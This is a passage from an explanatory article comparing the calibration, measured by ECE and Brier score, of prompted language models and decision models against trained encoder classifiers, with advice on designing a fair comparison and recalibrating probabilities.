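| Strands Decider 2B (decision model) | 0.088 | 0.301 | 0.037 | 0.292 |
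| Qwen3.5-4B, prompted | 0.074 | 0.309 | 0.046 | 0.301 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, prompted | 0.104 | 0.403 | 0.058 | 0.379 |
| Encoder trained on the same dataset | 0.129 | 0.305 | 0.047 | 0.272 |
| Encoder trained on another dataset | 0.226 | 0.527 | 0.059 | 0.440 |

Before recalibration, all three decision models had a lower ECE than the encoder trained on the same dataset, and the differences were too large to be due to chance. The encoder was strongly overconfident, like the fine-tuned transformers in Fonseca and colleagues' experiments. Its average temperature was 2.8, compared with about 1.4 for Jev and OpenAI Decisions. Strands Decider was slightly underconfident, with a temperature of 0.8.

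After recalibration, the decision models and this encoder no longer differed detectably in ECE. Some of the test sets are small (the smallest has 163 posts), and by a rough calculation even perfectly calibrated systems would average an ECE of 0.03 to 0.04 on them. Little measurable miscalibration therefore remained in the decision models or the encoder. The Brier scores of Jev, OpenAI Decisions and the encoder were also nearly the same, at 0.265 to 0.272, while Strands Decider's was significantly higher than the encoder's. A second encoder, tested on eight of the datasets, gave similar results.

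The decision models' raw probabilities were better calibrated than the encoder's, but fitting a single parameter to labelled posts removes the encoder's disadvantage. Anyone who has trained an encoder on the target dataset already has labelled posts and can hold some back for this.

The result is different when the encoder is trained on one dataset and tested on another. Its ECE was then about 0.2, and its Brier score stayed far above those of the decision models even after recalibration. Proper recalibration also requires labelled posts from the new source, which are often unavailable in practice. A temperature fitted on the original dataset reduced the ECE only to between 0.10 and 0.12, slightly worse than the uncorrected decision models.

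Piccolo and colleagues don't report a base-rate forecast, but we can calculate one for GoEmotions from its class counts. Of its 3,104 test posts, 2,034 express joy, 661 anger, 320 sadness and 89 fear, so the base-rate forecast scores about 0.514. A uniform forecast would score 0.75 on any four-class dataset. The average score of 0.527 for encoders trained elsewhere may therefore be little better than the base-rate score on the more unbalanced datasets.

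Results on individual datasets differ widely from the averages, in both directions. On GoEmotions, with 24,802 training posts, the encoders beat the leading untrained systems by 17 to 22 points of macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over classes). On a German dataset with 1,388 training posts, they trailed those systems by 13 to 16 points. GoEmotions also has an unusual definition of joy that combines many positive emotions, and a model can learn this definition only from labels. Piccolo and colleagues can't separate its effect from that of the larger training set. Like GoEmotions, Thumbtack's task has many labelled examples and categories that follow their own conventions, in this case the company's, so a large advantage for the trained classifier there is not surprising.

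The study only partly answers the original question, because it has four classes instead of 95 and its trained models are fine-tuned encoders. Two of the decision models are closed products, so we don't know how they compute their probabilities. The comparison with the two Qwen models is closest to ordinary prompting. The larger Qwen model had a lower ECE than the encoder before recalibration and nearly the same Brier score, but after recalibration the encoder was ahead by about 0.03.

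### Designing a fair test

A fair comparison would give the trained classifier and the prompted model the same labelled examples. The classifier can learn from them, and the prompted model can use them as examples in the prompt, to estimate class frequencies, or for recalibration. Anyone who wants to check a prompted model needs labelled examples, so working without them isn't realistic for long. Buckmann and Hill point out that the number of labelled examples needed to show convincingly that GPT-4 is better is often enough to train a strong classifier.

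It is best to repeat the comparison with different amounts of labelled data, because the result can depend heavily on the number of labels as well as the language. Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues (2026), in *Does System One Transfer?*, did this for sentiment in ten regional languages of Indonesia. They trained classifiers on 10, 25, 50, 100, 250 and 500 sentences per language, with each larger set containing the smaller ones, and compared them with the untrained decision model Jev. They fixed their hypotheses and tests before they opened the test data. In nine of the languages, logistic regression on word counts needed more than 500 sentences before it reliably matched Jev's macro-F1. In Buginese, where Jev was weak, 25 sentences were enough.

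Fadli and colleagues compare calibration only between confidences of the same type, so they never compare a model's stated confidence with a probability taken from inside a model. This is cautious, but a fair comparison doesn't require it. If two systems each give a complete probability vector for the same classes, we can score both vectors against the true labels, however the probabilities were produced.

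The prompt must then allow for different degrees of certainty in the model's output. For many classes with long names, *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) organises the names in a tree that branches wherever they differ. With the categories appliance installation, appliance repair and landscaping, the tree first separates landscaping from the two appliance categories, then separates installation from repair. One of the paper's methods rescales the model's token probabilities at each branch so that they sum to one, then multiplies the rescaled probabilities along the path to each class to get that class's probability.

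1. At the first branch, the model gives "appliance" 0.30 and "landscaping" 0.10, which become 0.75 and 0.25.
2. After "appliance", it gives "installation" 0.60 and "repair" 0.20, which also become 0.75 and 0.25.
3. The three categories get $0.75\times0.75 \approx 0.56$, $0.75\times0.25 \approx 0.19$ and 0.25.

Cook and Song tested eleven open models on tasks with up to 151 classes. Methods based on token probabilities gave a right answer a higher confidence than a wrong one about 74% to 77% of the time, compared with 57% to 66% for stated confidence and repeated sampling. Stating confidence on a five-step verbal scale gave the best calibration overall but separated right from wrong answers much less well. Skipping tokens where only one continuation is possible cut the number of steps by 88% to 96% on the three largest sets of classes, with similar results. A method like this would be practical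 for Thumbtack's 95 categories if the model's token probabilities are available.

A comparison should also recalibrate both systems on held-out examples and report results before and after. The best correction may differ between the two, and sometimes no correction is best. On a dataset of central bank statements, Wang and colleagues found that temperature scaling lowered the ECE of one model's stated confidence from 0.355 to 0.036. But the same model's token probabilities started with an ECE of 0.063, which isotonic regression raised to 0.173. A fair procedure would choose each system's correction by Brier score, measured on examples that are not used to fit the correction or to run the final test.

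Both systems should be tested on the same later inputs, and the main result should be the difference in their multiclass Brier scores. We can calculate this difference for each request and then average. If the differences had a standard deviation of 0.5, Thumbtack's 7,488 test requests would give a standard error of about 0.006, small enough to detect a gap of 0.02. Results can also vary with the wording of the question and with chance in training. Piccolo and colleagues measured this variation by running each untrained system with four versions of the question and training each encoder three times.

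The results table should include the base-rate forecast, the reliability term and the resolution. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports all three for a task with two equally common outcomes. Its trained classifier has a Brier score of 0.177, against 0.250 for the base-rate forecast. The reliability term is 0.0075 and the resolution is 0.079, so recalibration could improve the score by less than 0.01, and most of the remaining error has other causes. The same breakdown for Thumbtack's two systems would show how much of the 0.15 gap between them came from the fixed scores and how much came from the prompted model being worse at telling the categories apart.
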